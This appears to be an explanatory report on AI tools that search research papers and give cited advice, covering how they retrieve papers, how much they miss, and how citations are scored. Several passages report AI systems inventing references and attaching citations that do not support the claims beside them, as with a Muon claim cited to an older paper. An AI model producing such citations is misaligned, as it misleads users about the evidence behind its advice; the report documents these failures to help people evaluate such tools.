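# AI systems that search research papers and give cited advice: how reliable they are and where they mislead

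## What are these systems, and how do they turn papers into advice?

Some AI systems search collections of research papers and give users cited recommendations, which are suggestions to do something specific, supported by one or more named papers. The user may be a scientist planning an experiment, an engineer choosing a method, or another AI program that writes code. The system may recommend a technique to try, an experiment to run, or a baseline, which is an existing method to compare a new one against. Every such system combines a search over papers with a language model, a program that has learned to write by training on a very large body of text.

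Paper Lantern (2026), which makes one such system, published an exchange between the system and a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs code. The agent was looking for ways to train a small language model better, with five minutes of computing time per attempt. One option was to reduce the batch size, the amount of text the small model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. The agent asked for research on scaling batch size for short training runs. The system listed four approaches, starting with a square-root rule that divides the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, by $\sqrt{2}$ when the batch size halves. In support, it cited *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, a paper on arXiv, a public server for research papers. It also said the rule was "validated" for Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that makes the adjustments),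 on models of up to 160 million parameters.

A follow-up request returned specific settings. Many optimizers keep a running average of past squared gradients, and a number $\beta_2$ controls how slowly old values fade from it. The reply gave the new value as $\beta_2^{B^*/B}$, where $B$ is the old batch size and $B^*$ the new one. Halving the batch means taking the square root of $\beta_2$, so 0.95 becomes about 0.975, and the average still covers roughly the same amount of text even though each step processes half as much. The reply also included advice to halve the batch once and check that the model improved before halving it again, because noise dominates when batches are below some critical size. The agent did this, going from a batch size of 64K to 32K and later to 16K.

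### Three kinds of system

OpenScholar and Asta answer questions from the scientific literature. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, built OpenScholar to answer questions with short literature reviews. Asai, He and colleagues first described it in *OpenScholar* (2024), and *Nature* published the work in February 2026. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), it laid the groundwork for ScholarQA, which became the report writer in Asta, Ai2's current research assistant. Asta also has a paper finder, which returns a ranked list with a note on why each paper is relevant. Ai2's *Asta* page lists a small, openly released report-writing model from October 2026 and a tool from November that draws hypotheses from the literature for researchers to test.

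Question-answering systems give advice whenever a question calls for it, and many questions do. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) released a log of 258,935 queries to Asta's two tools from February to August 2025. Keywords and broad topics were the most common queries, but one user asked how often to collect mosquitoes for dengue surveillance, and another wanted a cheap way to build rapid antigen tests. Answering either question means giving a cited recommendation, even though that isn't the tools' main purpose.

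Omakase and Paper Lantern start from a particular project. Omakase, also from Ai2, grew out of a trial in which 28 researchers received emails with recommended papers for eight weeks. Siangliulue, Bragg and colleagues (2026), in *OMAKASE*, report that participants often found the papers interesting but did nothing with them. They wanted help with decisions, such as a set of candidate baselines while they were designing an experiment. The final version of Omakase monitors the researcher's existing project document, writes literature questions based on its current state, sends them to a separate system that produces long cited reports, and condenses the reports into suggestions. Siangliulue and colleagues call a suggestion actionable if it gives the researcher something definite to do, for instance to change a hypothesis, compare against a particular baseline or back up a claim with a certain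 paper. Paper Lantern does similar work for programmers. It plugs into a coding agent or a chat program, draws on more than two million computer science papers, and returns candidate methods with settings and known ways of failing.

A general deep research agent is a language model that plans and runs many searches, reads the results and writes a long, cited report on whatever the user asked about. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer one. These agents are not specific to science, and their reports cite research papers alongside blog posts, documentation and news. The reports are thorough, but Siangliulue and colleagues argue that their length is a problem, since the user still has to work out what to do.

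These systems also use one another. Omakase depends on a system that writes research reports. *Medea*, a paper on an AI agent for finding medical therapies, describes a literature module that collects and screens papers, then sends them to OpenScholar to write up. A paper's content may have passed through two or three language models before a user reads it as advice.

### From a question to a cited answer

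The shared machinery is retrieval-augmented generation: a language model writes its answer from documents fetched for the question, and not from memory alone. Asai and colleagues put it in one line,

$$y, C = G(x, R(x, D)),$$

where $x$ is the question, $D$ the store of papers, $R$ the retriever that picks passages from the store, and $G$ the language model that turns question and passages into an answer $y$ with citations $C$. Each citation points to a specific passage. OpenScholar makes a good example because its makers published every part of it.

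The store holds 45 million open-access papers. A script cuts the main text of each into blocks of 250 words, about half a printed page, and puts the paper's title in front of every block, which gives 234 million passages. The search treats each passage as a separate item, so if a paper states a result in one block and its main limitation three blocks later, the search may return one without the other. The store includes papers only up to October 2024, and Asai and colleagues ran their main experiments with an older edition that stops in January 2023. AdaGC, a method for keeping training stable that Paper Lantern recommended to the same coding agent, dates from February 2025, so the store itself does not contain it.

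OpenScholar runs three searches for each question. The main one uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. OpenScholar computes an embedding for every passage in advance, then computes one for each new question and takes the 100 passages whose embeddings are nearest to it. This search can find a passage that shares no words with the question.

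For the keyword search, a language model first turns the question into search terms, because Semantic Scholar, the academic search engine that OpenScholar queries, handles long questions poorly. For each term, the system retrieves only the abstracts of the ten most-cited papers. Finally, a web search restricted to academic sites such as arXiv and PubMed (the main index of biomedical papers) returns up to ten results. The system gets the full text of open-access papers and the abstracts of the rest. The keyword and web searches let the system find papers newer than those in its store.

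By now there are over a hundred candidate passages, sometimes as many as a thousand. A step called reranking sorts them again, using a slower model that reads the question and each passage together and scores the pair. The earlier embedding model processed them separately, so it can detect that both concern learning rates but miss that they concern different optimizers. Another language model, Llama 3 70B, produced the reranker's training labels by rating passages from 1 to 5 for relevance, without human judges. OpenScholar then adjusts the scores using each paper's citation count and keeps at most three passages from any one paper.

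Very little of the searched text reaches the language model. For questions that need several papers, Asai and colleagues passed it ten passages, or about 2,500 words if all of them come from the store. Everything in the first draft comes either from those passages or from what the model learned in training.

The model writes a draft with a citation marker for each passage it uses. It then criticizes the draft in up to three sentences, for instance saying that the answer covers results on only one type of task and should include others. If a criticism points to missing content, the model writes a new search query, and the system repeats the whole retrieval process and adds the new passages to the old ones. The model revises the draft once for each criticism. Revision does not always help. When Asai and colleagues had a language model compare first and final drafts, it sometimes preferred the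 first because the final one had become repetitive or over-edited.

In the last step, the same model checks the answer for scientific claims that need a citation but lack one, and adds citations from the passages it already has. This makes the answer easier to verify, but because some citations are added after the sentences they support, a reader cannot assume that a sentence came from the cited passage. ScholarQA works in the opposite order. According to Information Today's *Ai2 introduces Ai2 ScholarQA*, it keeps the 50 best passages, extracts quotations from them, arranges the quotations into an outline, and only then writes the answer.

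### From an answer to an instruction

To turn an answer about the literature into advice, a language model has to compare the papers' findings with what the user is trying to do. In this step, it often goes beyond those findings.

An example on Paper Lantern's product page begins with a request to add chunking to a program, which means splitting documents into passages, much as OpenScholar does. The system identifies the documents as technical, drawn from several sources and needing accurate treatment. It picks out four recent papers and explains why each matters for this case. It then recommends combining a chunking method from one paper with a pruning method from another, which it presents as the most benefit for the least work. It cites a source for each method, but none for combining them or for its estimate of the work involved.

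The advice can also depart from the cited method. Paper Lantern's *9 Benchmarks* (2026) describes a coding agent whose task was to write software tests that catch planted bugs. The system found two papers whose methods involve running the tests, checking which bugs they miss, and improving them. The agent could not run anything while it was writing, so the system changed the method. It had the agent analyse the code to identify possible bugs and include the list in its instructions to the model. The change was sensible, but the papers' experiments tested the original loop, so their results are only indirect evidence about the version the agent used.

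### When the agent picks the searches

OpenScholar's designers decided which searches to run and in what order, and the model can influence the searches only when it criticises its draft. In an agent, the language model decides after each result what to search for next, which references to follow and when to stop. Ai2 says Asta's paper finder works this way, breaking a query into components, searching, following citations and judging the relevance of what it finds. DR Tulu, Ai2's successor to the OpenScholar work, also searches in several steps.

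An agent can learn a field's vocabulary as it searches. A user who asks why a model's training keeps becoming unstable may not know the phrase "gradient clipping", but the first paper the agent opens will probably contain it, and the agent can use it in the next query. However, each search then depends on the earlier ones. If the agent misreads the problem at the start, it may keep searching for the wrong topic, and the final report will look just as well sourced. The same question can also lead to different papers on different days, because the model may phrase its queries differently.

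When to stop searching is also a choice, often made for the sake of speed. Ai2's *Getting Started Guide* says that the paper finder runs in a fast mode by default and retrieves fewer papers at first, to save the user a two- or three-minute wait. Users can ask for a more thorough search, but those who haven't read the guide will probably assume the quick search is the full one.

In the batch-size exchange, the coding agent chose what to ask before Paper Lantern did anything. If the agent had asked about the learning rate or the choice of optimizer instead of batch size, it would have received different papers and advice.

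### arXiv and its preprints

Much of what these systems cite, especially in computer science, comes from arXiv, a free online archive that the physicist Paul Ginsparg started in 1991 and that now holds more than three million papers. Most are preprints, which authors make public before peer review, the process in which a journal or conference asks other specialists to assess a paper before accepting it. Some preprints are never peer reviewed, and if one is later published, the arXiv copy may differ from the published version.

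arXiv does screen what it receives. Volunteer moderators, specialists with advanced degrees, check each submission before it appears. Its *Submission Guidelines* ask for "topical and refereeable" work, and refereeable is a modest standard: the paper has to be the kind of thing a referee could assess. Moderators do not check the experiments or give authors feedback. There is one partial exception. As The Decoder reported, arXiv now wants review articles and position papers in computer science to have passed peer review elsewhere first, after a flood of them, many written with AI.

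The rise in submissions extends beyond reviews. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, a record and about twice the number in September 2024. On October 1, arXiv began limiting authors to two new papers a month while it decides how to handle the volume. The total still rose to 42,000 new papers in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). arXiv also suspends authors when it finds unmistakable traces of careless AI use. CERN Courier gives as examples citations of papers that do not exist and a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. Such papers can stay in the collection, where a search system can retrieve them, until a detection program or a reader catches them.

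Authors can also replace a paper on arXiv at any time. Each replacement becomes a new numbered version under the same identifier, and a link without a version number leads to the newest one. Most changes are corrections or additions, but they can be much larger, according to arXiv's help page *Submission Version Availability*. The title and list of authors can differ between versions. When authors split a long paper in two, one of the shorter papers keeps the old identifier, and a result someone cited last year may now be in the other. A careful citation therefore includes the version number.

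Authors can withdraw a paper but cannot delete it. The help page *Withdrawing an article* explains that a withdrawal creates a new version that states the reason and has no text to download, while the earlier versions stay readable in full. This preserves the historical record, but a search system can still copy the flawed text without the notice, which belongs to a different version.

### What a cited recommendation takes for granted

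A cited recommendation depends on five claims, most of them unstated. Only one, that the paper exists, is visible in the citation, and each of the other four needs its own evidence. The questions that follow test all five, using the batch-size advice as an example.

1. The paper exists. Language models can produce references to papers that nobody wrote, so this is worth checking, and it is the easiest of the five to check. The paper on scaling rules is real.

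2. The paper is a good choice among those available. Paper Lantern returned four approaches and ranked one first. Nothing in the reply lets a reader judge whether the search missed a better one, or whether a better one was among the three ranked lower.

3. The paper contains what the advice attributes to it. This one derives square-root rules for two older optimizers, Adam and RMSprop, and dates from May 2022. Muon appeared in late 2024. The remark about tests with Muon on models of up to 160 million parameters almost certainly comes from some other source, yet it stands right behind this citation with no other reference beside it.

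4. The result is sound and current. A paper may contain an error that no referee looked for. Its authors may have corrected or withdrawn it, later work may have overtaken it, and its abstract may promise more than its experiments support.

5. Acting on the advice will help in the user's case. The coding agent was training a model of about seven million parameters for five minutes at a time, and evidence from much larger models helps only if the rule carries over to one that small. Paper Lantern reports that it did. In the same run the agent tried two other techniques from recent papers, and neither suited the model's architecture.

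## How do the systems choose papers, and what do they miss?

A cited recommendation can name a real paper, describe it correctly and still be poor advice, because the system left out a better paper. Researchers measure how much a search misses by asking questions for which they already have a list of good papers, then counting how many of those papers a system finds. In most of these tests, the systems found fewer than half.

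### Similar papers and useful papers

Most search tools, whether they use keywords or embeddings, rank papers by their similarity to the question, so they tend to return papers on the same subject. The solution may be in a paper about something else. *INSPIRE* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem about a camera that captures many wavelengths of light in a single shot. The paper that later tackled it used a state-space model, a kind of neural network known mainly for handling long sequences such as text. A search for papers about the camera will return plenty on that topic but may return none that explains state-space models.

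In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how common this is with 184 researchers who had led 207 recent computer science projects. Each researcher checked a short description of the research question as it stood at the start, then went through a set of earlier papers and marked those that had helped the project or could have. The papers they rejected were also on topic, because either the finished paper cited them or a search program had ranked them highly. Measured by shared words and by embeddings, the rejected papers were at least as similar to the research question as the helpful ones.

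The researchers' explanations suggest why. They most often credited a paper for a technique they could adapt, a finding that supported a direction, an idea they could extend to a new setting, or a limitation that prompted a new approach. A paper can help in any of these ways without sharing the project's subject, and 49.5% of the helpful papers came from outside that subject.

Kim and colleagues also gave the questions to systems that searched a collection of 191,000 papers. They measured recall, the share of the relevant papers that appeared in each system's top 20 results. The best embedding model reached 48%. OpenScholar's embedding model, trained on scientific text, reached about 24%. The best agent built on an older language model reached 42%. An agent built on Claude Fable 5.1, a much newer model, reached 51%, but its training data may have included the finished papers.

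The gap between 48% and 42% is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the helpful papers on the narrower questions were never cited in the finished paper, and Kim and colleagues had found candidates of that kind partly with the same embedding model that came first. On each project's central question, where nearly all the helpful papers came from the finished paper's references, that model and the best of the older agents tied at 37%, so repeated searching made no difference there.

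Follow-up experiments narrow down the cause. Letting an agent read beyond the abstracts changed recall by at most four points. Having a language model reword the question did not consistently improve recall, and two versions of that method made it much worse. But giving an agent the finished paper's reference list raised its recall on the central questions from 39% to 74%, which suggests that the agents could use good leads but had trouble working out what to search for.

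### Where the useful papers get lost

INSPIRE (September 2026) traces this trouble step by step. Ding and colleagues started with 476 influential computer science papers from 2025 and 2026, which they call targets. For each target, a language model described the problem in about 180 words, leaving out the method and the results. An agent used the description to search only literature from at least three months before the target appeared. It then submitted up to ten papers, ranked by how much they would help with the problem.

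The hidden answers are earlier papers that the target cited and built on. Three language models graded each reference by its role. A paper whose ideas are central to the target's method scores 7 points, one that supplies an important component scores 3, and one that gives background scores 1. Papers that supply tools or data rather than ideas score roughly half as much. The graders had instructions to mark down famous papers, since any keyword search would find them. Each target has at most ten hidden answers, none more than four years older than the target.

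The main score is nDCG@10, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. It rewards an agent for finding valuable papers and for placing them near the top:

$$\text{nDCG@10} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{10} g_j / \log_2(j+1)}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} g^*_j / \log_2(j+1)}.$$

Here $g_j$ is the number of points for the paper that the agent put in position $j$, and $g^*_j$ is the number for the paper in that position in a perfect answer, which scores 1. The divisor $\log_2(j+1)$ reduces the reward for papers lower in the list. It is 1 for first place, 1.585 for second, 2 for third and 2.322 for fourth.

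Suppose a target built on three hidden papers: A, worth 7 points, B, worth 3, and C, worth 1. A perfect answer lists them in that order and collects

$$\frac{7}{1} + \frac{3}{1.585} + \frac{1}{2} = 9.393.$$

Now suppose the agent's searches find A and B but not C. The agent rejects B and ranks A fourth, behind three papers worth no points. A adds $7/2.322 = 3.015$ points, so the agent's score is $3.015/9.393 = 0.321$.

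The same arithmetic shows how many points each mistake lost. The agent would have scored 0.947 with A first and B second, the best answer possible from the papers it saw. It would have scored 0.745 with A alone in first place. So missing C lost 0.053, dropping B lost 0.202, and ranking A too low lost 0.424. Ding and colleagues call these stages exposure, selection and ranking. A useful paper may never appear in the search results, may appear but be dropped, or may be kept but ranked too low to matter much.

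The averages over all 476 targets look quite different from the example, with most of the loss at the start:

| Model | After exposure | After selection | After ranking (final nDCG@10) | Targets with no useful paper exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.480 | 0.386 | 0.284 | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.323 | 0.269 | 0.189 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.326 | 0.233 | 0.164 | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.290 | 0.218 | 0.151 | 35.3% |
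| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.184 | 0.148 | 0.110 | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.153 | 0.119 | 0.082 | 56.1% |

Claude Opus 5, the strongest model tested, lost 0.520 at exposure, 0.094 at selection and 0.102 at ranking. The exposure loss, nearly three quarters of the total, came from papers that never appeared in its search results.

Opus 5 submitted at least one useful paper for 72.3% of targets. It never saw one for 17.4%, and for the remaining 10% or so it saw at least one but submitted none. Among targets with enough hidden answers, it submitted at least three for only 32.1% and at least five for only 6.7%. One good paper may be enough for a user who wants something to try, but a user who wants to know which of several methods is best needs papers on each of them.

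Gemini 3.5 Flash made about 35 calls to its search tools per problem, compared with 21 for Opus 5, but scored about half as much, so more searching did not make up for poor searching. Still, every model benefited from continuing to search. Halfway through their searches, the models had reached only 64% to 74% of their final exposure scores. A user who accepts a quick search by default, as in Asta's paper finder, probably also misses some useful papers.

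These search habits can improve with training. Ding and colleagues trained the weakest model, Qwen3.6, on examples of successful searches for other, earlier targets. Its final score doubled from 0.082 to 0.166, and the share of targets for which its searches found no useful paper fell from 56.1% to 29.4%. The search tool and the number of searches allowed stayed the same, so the improvement came from better queries and better use of the results.

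### One reference list among many

The target's authors solved the problem by one route, but another team might have solved it by a different one, building on different papers. An agent that found all of those papers would score zero. Ding and colleagues accept this limitation and describe the score as measuring recovery of one actual line of work. Because of the four-year limit, older classics also earn nothing, even if they are exactly what the user should read.

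ScholarCatalyst indicates roughly how much a reference list leaves out. On the narrower questions, which approached a project from one research area, 43.6% of the papers that the researchers marked as helpful did not appear in the finished paper's references. The researchers had not come across some of these at the time. INSPIRE would not credit an agent for finding any of the omitted papers.

So a perfect score is out of reach, and 0.284 probably understates how useful the submitted papers were. Kim and colleagues provide limited evidence of how well an expert would score, from a single project whose coauthors labelled papers separately. Coauthors picked only about seven papers per question but recovered 43% to 60% of the first author's choices, and 84% to 88% of their picks matched. The best search system recovered 24% in its top five across the whole benchmark. The coauthors knew how the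 project had turned out, and this was only one project, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the systems could improve a lot.

INSPIRE's scores may also be too high, because a description can give away part of the solution. When Ding and colleagues asked a language model to identify the target paper behind the camera problem, it could not name the paper, but it did guess that a state-space model was involved. The models may also have memorized some of the target papers in training. The comparisons between models and the before-and-after result for Qwen3.6 are more reliable than the absolute scores.

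*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the objection by using surveys, which are articles that set out to cover a whole research area. A survey's author has less freedom to leave out a rival approach. The benchmark contains 72 highly cited surveys about language models, which cite 3,815 papers in total, an average of 53 each. Zhang and colleagues gave the surveys' topics to seven deep research agents through their ordinary product interfaces and counted how many of the cited papers the agents returned.

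The best agent, built on OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 20.9%, or about 11 of 53 papers. Its precision, the share of the papers it found that were relevant, was 29.3%. The agents from Gemini and Grok reached recalls of 15.2% and 12.8%, and the other four stayed below 7%. Recall was this low even though in 119 of 504 runs the agent found the survey whose references it was supposed to recover. Zhang and colleagues later tested three current agents and got a recall of at most 25.1%. Those agents did better mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

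The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested left out at least three quarters of the papers the experts had included. Surveys cite many papers for completeness, and a user who wants one good baseline doesn't need all 53. The omissions matter more to someone who asks for an overview of the options and assumes the report is one, because nothing in a long report with dozens of references shows how much is missing.

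### The search engine underneath

An agent can only choose among the papers its search engine returns, so the same agent can do well with one engine and badly with another. *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference by keeping DR Tulu, Ai2's research agent, fixed and swapping its search tool, using collections of roughly 40,000 to 50,000 papers in each of four broad fields.

Half of the 1,200 questions describe a single paper through clues, such as its year, its number of authors, a result from one of its figures, and references it shares with another named paper. With five results per search, DR Tulu found the right paper 75.8% of the time using BM25, a standard keyword method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and 46.9% and 38.7% of the time using two embedding models. The right paper had often ranked just below the cut-off, so all three tools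 did better with ten results. The better embedding model gained the most, rising from 46.9% to 63.0%.

Hu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to DR Tulu writing its queries as strings of keywords, while the embedding models learned from questions in natural language. In one case, the agent was looking for a paper that used "physics-informed" heuristics, meaning rules of thumb drawn from physics. One embedding model returned papers with that phrase in their titles. The agent based its next queries on those results, which brought back more papers of the same kind, and each round took it further from the paper it needed. This did not happen when the agent used BM25.

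BM25's advantage disappeared on the other half of the questions, which ask for background reading on a research problem. With ten results per search, the better embedding model reached a recall of 33.0% and BM25 30.7%. In ScholarCatalyst, the questions describe an unsolved problem and contain no clues about any particular paper. BM25's recall on the central questions there was 23%, against 37% to 39% for the best embedding models. Keyword search seems to work well when the user or the agent already knows some details of the paper, and poorly when they know only the problem, as in most requests for advice. It therefore makes sense that OpenScholar runs both types of search.

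### Commercial tools against completed reviews

Systematic reviews in medicine provide a stricter test than the reference list of an ordinary paper. A systematic review tries to collect all the studies that bear on a question, using documented searches of several databases and fixed rules for what to include, so its list of included studies is closer to complete.

*Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) compared Elicit, a commercial research assistant, with four completed reviews. The reviews covered the harms of vaping, the cost-effectiveness of programmes to increase physical activity, drugs in fertility treatment, and breast reconstruction. In February and March 2025, Lau and Golder gave Elicit each review's question. Elicit selected the 500 papers it ranked most relevant, then screened them against inclusion rules that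 Lau and Golder had matched to the original review.

Elicit found an average of 39.5% of the eligible studies, ranging from 25.5% for physical activity to 69.2% for fertility treatment, while the original searches found an average of 94.5%. But about 42% of the papers Elicit selected belonged in the review, compared with about 8% of the much larger set that human reviewers had to screen. Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the original searches had missed.

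The losses follow the same pattern as in INSPIRE. Across the four cases, Elicit missed 125 of the 195 studies in the original reviews. Of these, 91 were never among the 500 papers it retrieved, and the screening step rejected the other 34. One rejected study met every rule but scored 4.8, when inclusion required more than 4.8. Of the 91 studies that Elicit didn't retrieve, 76 were in Semantic Scholar, the database it searched, but it did not rank them high enough.

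Elicit's own figure is far higher. It reports that a single search retrieved 95% of the studies included in 888 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews. That figure covers only the search, while the 39.5% also reflects losses in screening. The fair comparison is with the 53% of studies (104 of 195) that reached Elicit's list of 500 in Lau and Golder's test. Some of the large remaining gap may be real improvement, and some may come from longer lists, since returning more papers can raise recall but never lower it. The current version of Elicit can gather up to 40,000 papers for a review and can run keyword searches alongside its own. A user who asks a quick question and reads the first ten results gets little benefit from this.

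Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) examined short lists of that kind in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*. They put four questions about a pacemaker treatment for heart failure to five tools: ChatGPT-5 with web search, Elicit, Consensus (which answers questions from research papers), Scite (which tracks whether later papers support or dispute earlier ones) and PubMed. They phrased each question several ways and took up to ten papers from each reply. Together, the tools missed 26 of the 59 primary references in the best systematic reviews on the four questions.

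Di Febo and colleagues also had three heart specialists rate every paper without knowing where it came from. In a typical ChatGPT-5 reply, 90% of the papers were relevant, compared with 20% in a typical Scite reply. The other systems fell in between. A system can therefore have high precision and low recall. Nearly everything on ChatGPT-5's list was worth reading, but readers couldn't tell from the list what was missing.

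In a further test, ChatGPT-5 had to list as many clinical studies as each review contained, and it named 25 of the reviews' 59. The specialists judged 18 of the 34 it missed to be relevant and seven to be key evidence. But ChatGPT-5 also named seven studies that they considered key and the reviews did not include. Even systematic reviews can miss important studies, and a reader would have found more of the key evidence by using both lists than by relying on either one.

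There is much less evidence on Undermind, an agent that reads hundreds of papers for each question and follows their citations. Booth, in *A Discussion of Agentic Tools for Literature Identification*, lists a comparison that found Undermind located more relevant work than Google Scholar, and a librarian's product review. Neither measures what share of the papers in a completed systematic review Undermind finds. *Engaging members of a UK Somali community in identifying dementia research priorities* used Undermind in early 2025 and also ran a conventional database search because so few evaluations were available.

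Booth also notes that Elicit, Consensus and Undermind all rely heavily on Semantic Scholar, so finding the same paper in all three is weaker confirmation than it seems. If Semantic Scholar lacks a paper, all three are likely to miss it.

### Asking the same question twice

AI tools often return different lists of papers for the same search, whereas a keyword search in PubMed gives everyone who runs it on the same day the same list. *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* (2026) reports running the same search twice in several tools and comparing the lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of sources on both lists divided by the number of distinct sources across the two. Consensus had the highest overlap, at 28.0%, followed by ChatGPT at 25.0%, You.com at 17.6% and Perplexity at 11.8%. At 28%, two lists of 50 papers would have about 22 in common.

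*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing across users. Groups of medical librarians gave identical requests to six chat tools in August and September 2024, and most tools gave different librarians very different papers. The tools have changed a lot since then, and the librarians did not all use the same versions, so the exact amount of disagreement means little now.

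This instability also affects the other comparisons. Di Febo and colleagues submitted each prompt once, and so did *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), a test of general-purpose AI tools as they stood in July and August 2026. Small differences between tools may therefore be no larger than the differences between two runs of the same tool.

Comparing repeated runs of a search helps users judge its results. Papers that appear every time are at least a stable result of the search. If a second run finds many new and relevant papers, the first run missed a lot, and its claims about the "best" available method deserve less trust.

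### Preferences for certain papers

Missing papers matter more when a system tends to miss the same kinds than when it misses papers at random, because its advice will then lean in a particular direction and repeating the search won't correct it. Some preferences for certain kinds of paper are part of a system's design or have been measured, while others are only plausible.

The systems' clearest preference is for highly cited papers. OpenScholar's designers made it rank papers partly by citation count. Commercial tools also seem to return highly cited papers. In Di Febo and colleagues' cardiology test, the median paper from ChatGPT-5 had 130 citations, compared with 102 for Consensus, 97 for Elicit, 45 for Scite and 31 for PubMed.

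Those medians show that all four AI tools tended to return more prominent papers than PubMed did. They don't show that the tools preferred a prominent paper to a better obscure one. ChatGPT-5 also returned the most relevant papers, and in an established medical field the most important trials are usually among the most cited. To separate the two, one would have to compare papers of equal relevance and different citation counts. If the preference is real, it will do little harm to a user who wants a standard baseline, and more to one who wants a recent or little-known method that beats it. (Citation counts also favour older work, which has had longer to collect them.)

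Open access is a second possible source of bias. OpenScholar gets only the abstracts of paywalled papers, so it can't base advice on details from their main text. Booth suspects that AI search tools favour open-access and well-indexed work. Lau and Golder's data offer only weak evidence on this. Of the 76 missed studies that were in Semantic Scholar, 51 were open access, so paywalls cannot explain most of the misses. Testing whether Elicit missed paywalled studies more often than open-access ones would require the open-access share among the studies it found. One result is evidence against a bias towards well-indexed work. In the fertility review, all four of the extra trials that Elicit found were absent from MEDLINE and Embase, the two main medical databases.

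How much the user's wording matters depends on how much it changes. Di Febo and colleagues tried four phrasings of each question, from a practical query to a direct request for references, and found no significant difference in how relevant the results were. But their example phrasings all contain the treatment's technical name, "cardiac resynchronization therapy". A patient or an engineer who didn't know the name would have given the tools much less to search with, and the study did not test that. SAGE's physics-informed example shows that a single phrase can strongly skew a search when the engine gives it too much weight.

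A user's assumptions may matter more than their wording, but the evidence for this is only anecdotal. Booth asked Claude for a short scientific review demonstrating that eating eggs is good for hair loss. Claude had no direct trials to rely on, so it wrote a review that argued from the nutrients in eggs and gave no references. A neutral request for evidence on eggs and hair loss might have led to a different answer. Requests for technical advice can contain similar assumptions. If a programmer asks for papers showing that a smaller batch size helps, a system that searches for exactly that will leave out the papers showing that it doesn't.

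## Do the cited papers exist and support the advice?

Citations can still fail after a system has chosen its papers. A fabricated citation names a paper that does not exist. Citation support fails when a real paper does not back the sentence that cites it. Citation faithfulness fails when the paper backs the sentence but played no part in producing it, because the model already had its answer and looked for a source afterwards.

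The batch-size advice cites a real paper on scaling rules, but that paper is too old to support the remark about tests with Muon. The language model may also have learned the square-root rule in training and then cited a paper that agreed with it. We can't tell from the reply whether that happened.

### How to score citations

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced the measures that ScholarQABench and several later tests use. In their benchmark, ALCE, a system answers questions from a collection of 100-word passages and cites passages for each sentence. Citation recall is the share of sentences that have full support from their cited passages, taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. (Recall and precision of a search are different measures, which count papers found.)

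Write $\phi(p, s) = 1$ if the text $p$ supports everything in the sentence $s$, and 0 if it doesn't. A sentence $s$ with a set of cited passages $C$ has a recall of 1 if $C$ is not empty and $\phi(C, s) = 1$. A citation $c$ in that set is irrelevant if

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1,$$

which means that $c$ doesn't support the sentence alone and the other passages support it without $c$. A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. In ALCE, a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another supplies the values of $\phi$.

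Suppose a system writes three sentences about batch size from three passages. Passage P1 gives a square-root rule for Adam, P2 describes Adam without mentioning batch size, and P3 gives a square-root rule for RMSprop.

| Sentence | Citations | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam has a square-root rule for batch size. | P1, P2 | 1 | P1: 1, P2: 0 |
| The rule also works for Muon. | P1 | 0 | P1: 0 |
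| Adam and RMSprop both have square-root rules. | P1, P3 | 1 | P1: 1, P3: 1 |

In the first sentence, P1 is enough and P2 adds nothing. In the third, neither passage is enough alone, and removing either one breaks the support, so both count. Citation recall is $2/3 = 0.67$, and citation precision is $3/5 = 0.60$. Many studies combine the two in a single number, the citation F1, which here is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.60}{0.67 + 0.60} = 0.63.$$

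The sentence about Muon scores zero even if it is true, because the score depends only on what the cited passage contains. A sentence with one unsupported detail scores the same as one with no support. A system could also get a nearly perfect score by copying its top search result and citing it, so Gao and colleagues also measured whether the answers were correct and readable.

These results are dated, but they give a starting point. When given five Wikipedia passages per question, ChatGPT had 73.6% citation recall and 72.5% citation precision on factual questions. On open-ended "how" and "why" questions, about half of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support from their citations.

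### Papers and web addresses that never existed

Language models invent references most often when they work from memory. Asai and colleagues tested this on ScholarQABench, which includes nearly 3,000 expert-written questions that take several papers to answer. Without search, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, invented 78 to 90% of the papers it cited. Its citation F1 stayed below 1 out of 100 on all four sets of multi-paper questions, so even the papers that existed almost never supported the sentences that cited them, at least judging by their abstracts.

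Giving GPT-4o passages from OpenScholar's store raised its citation F1 to between 22 and 36, and the full OpenScholar process, which includes reranking and self-criticism, raised it to between 38 and 52. Asai and colleagues report that OpenScholar matched human experts on citation accuracy. But the versions of OpenScholar scored only 38 to 55 on the questions that experts also answered, so even while matching the experts, OpenScholar wrote many sentences that the automatic grader marked as unsupported.

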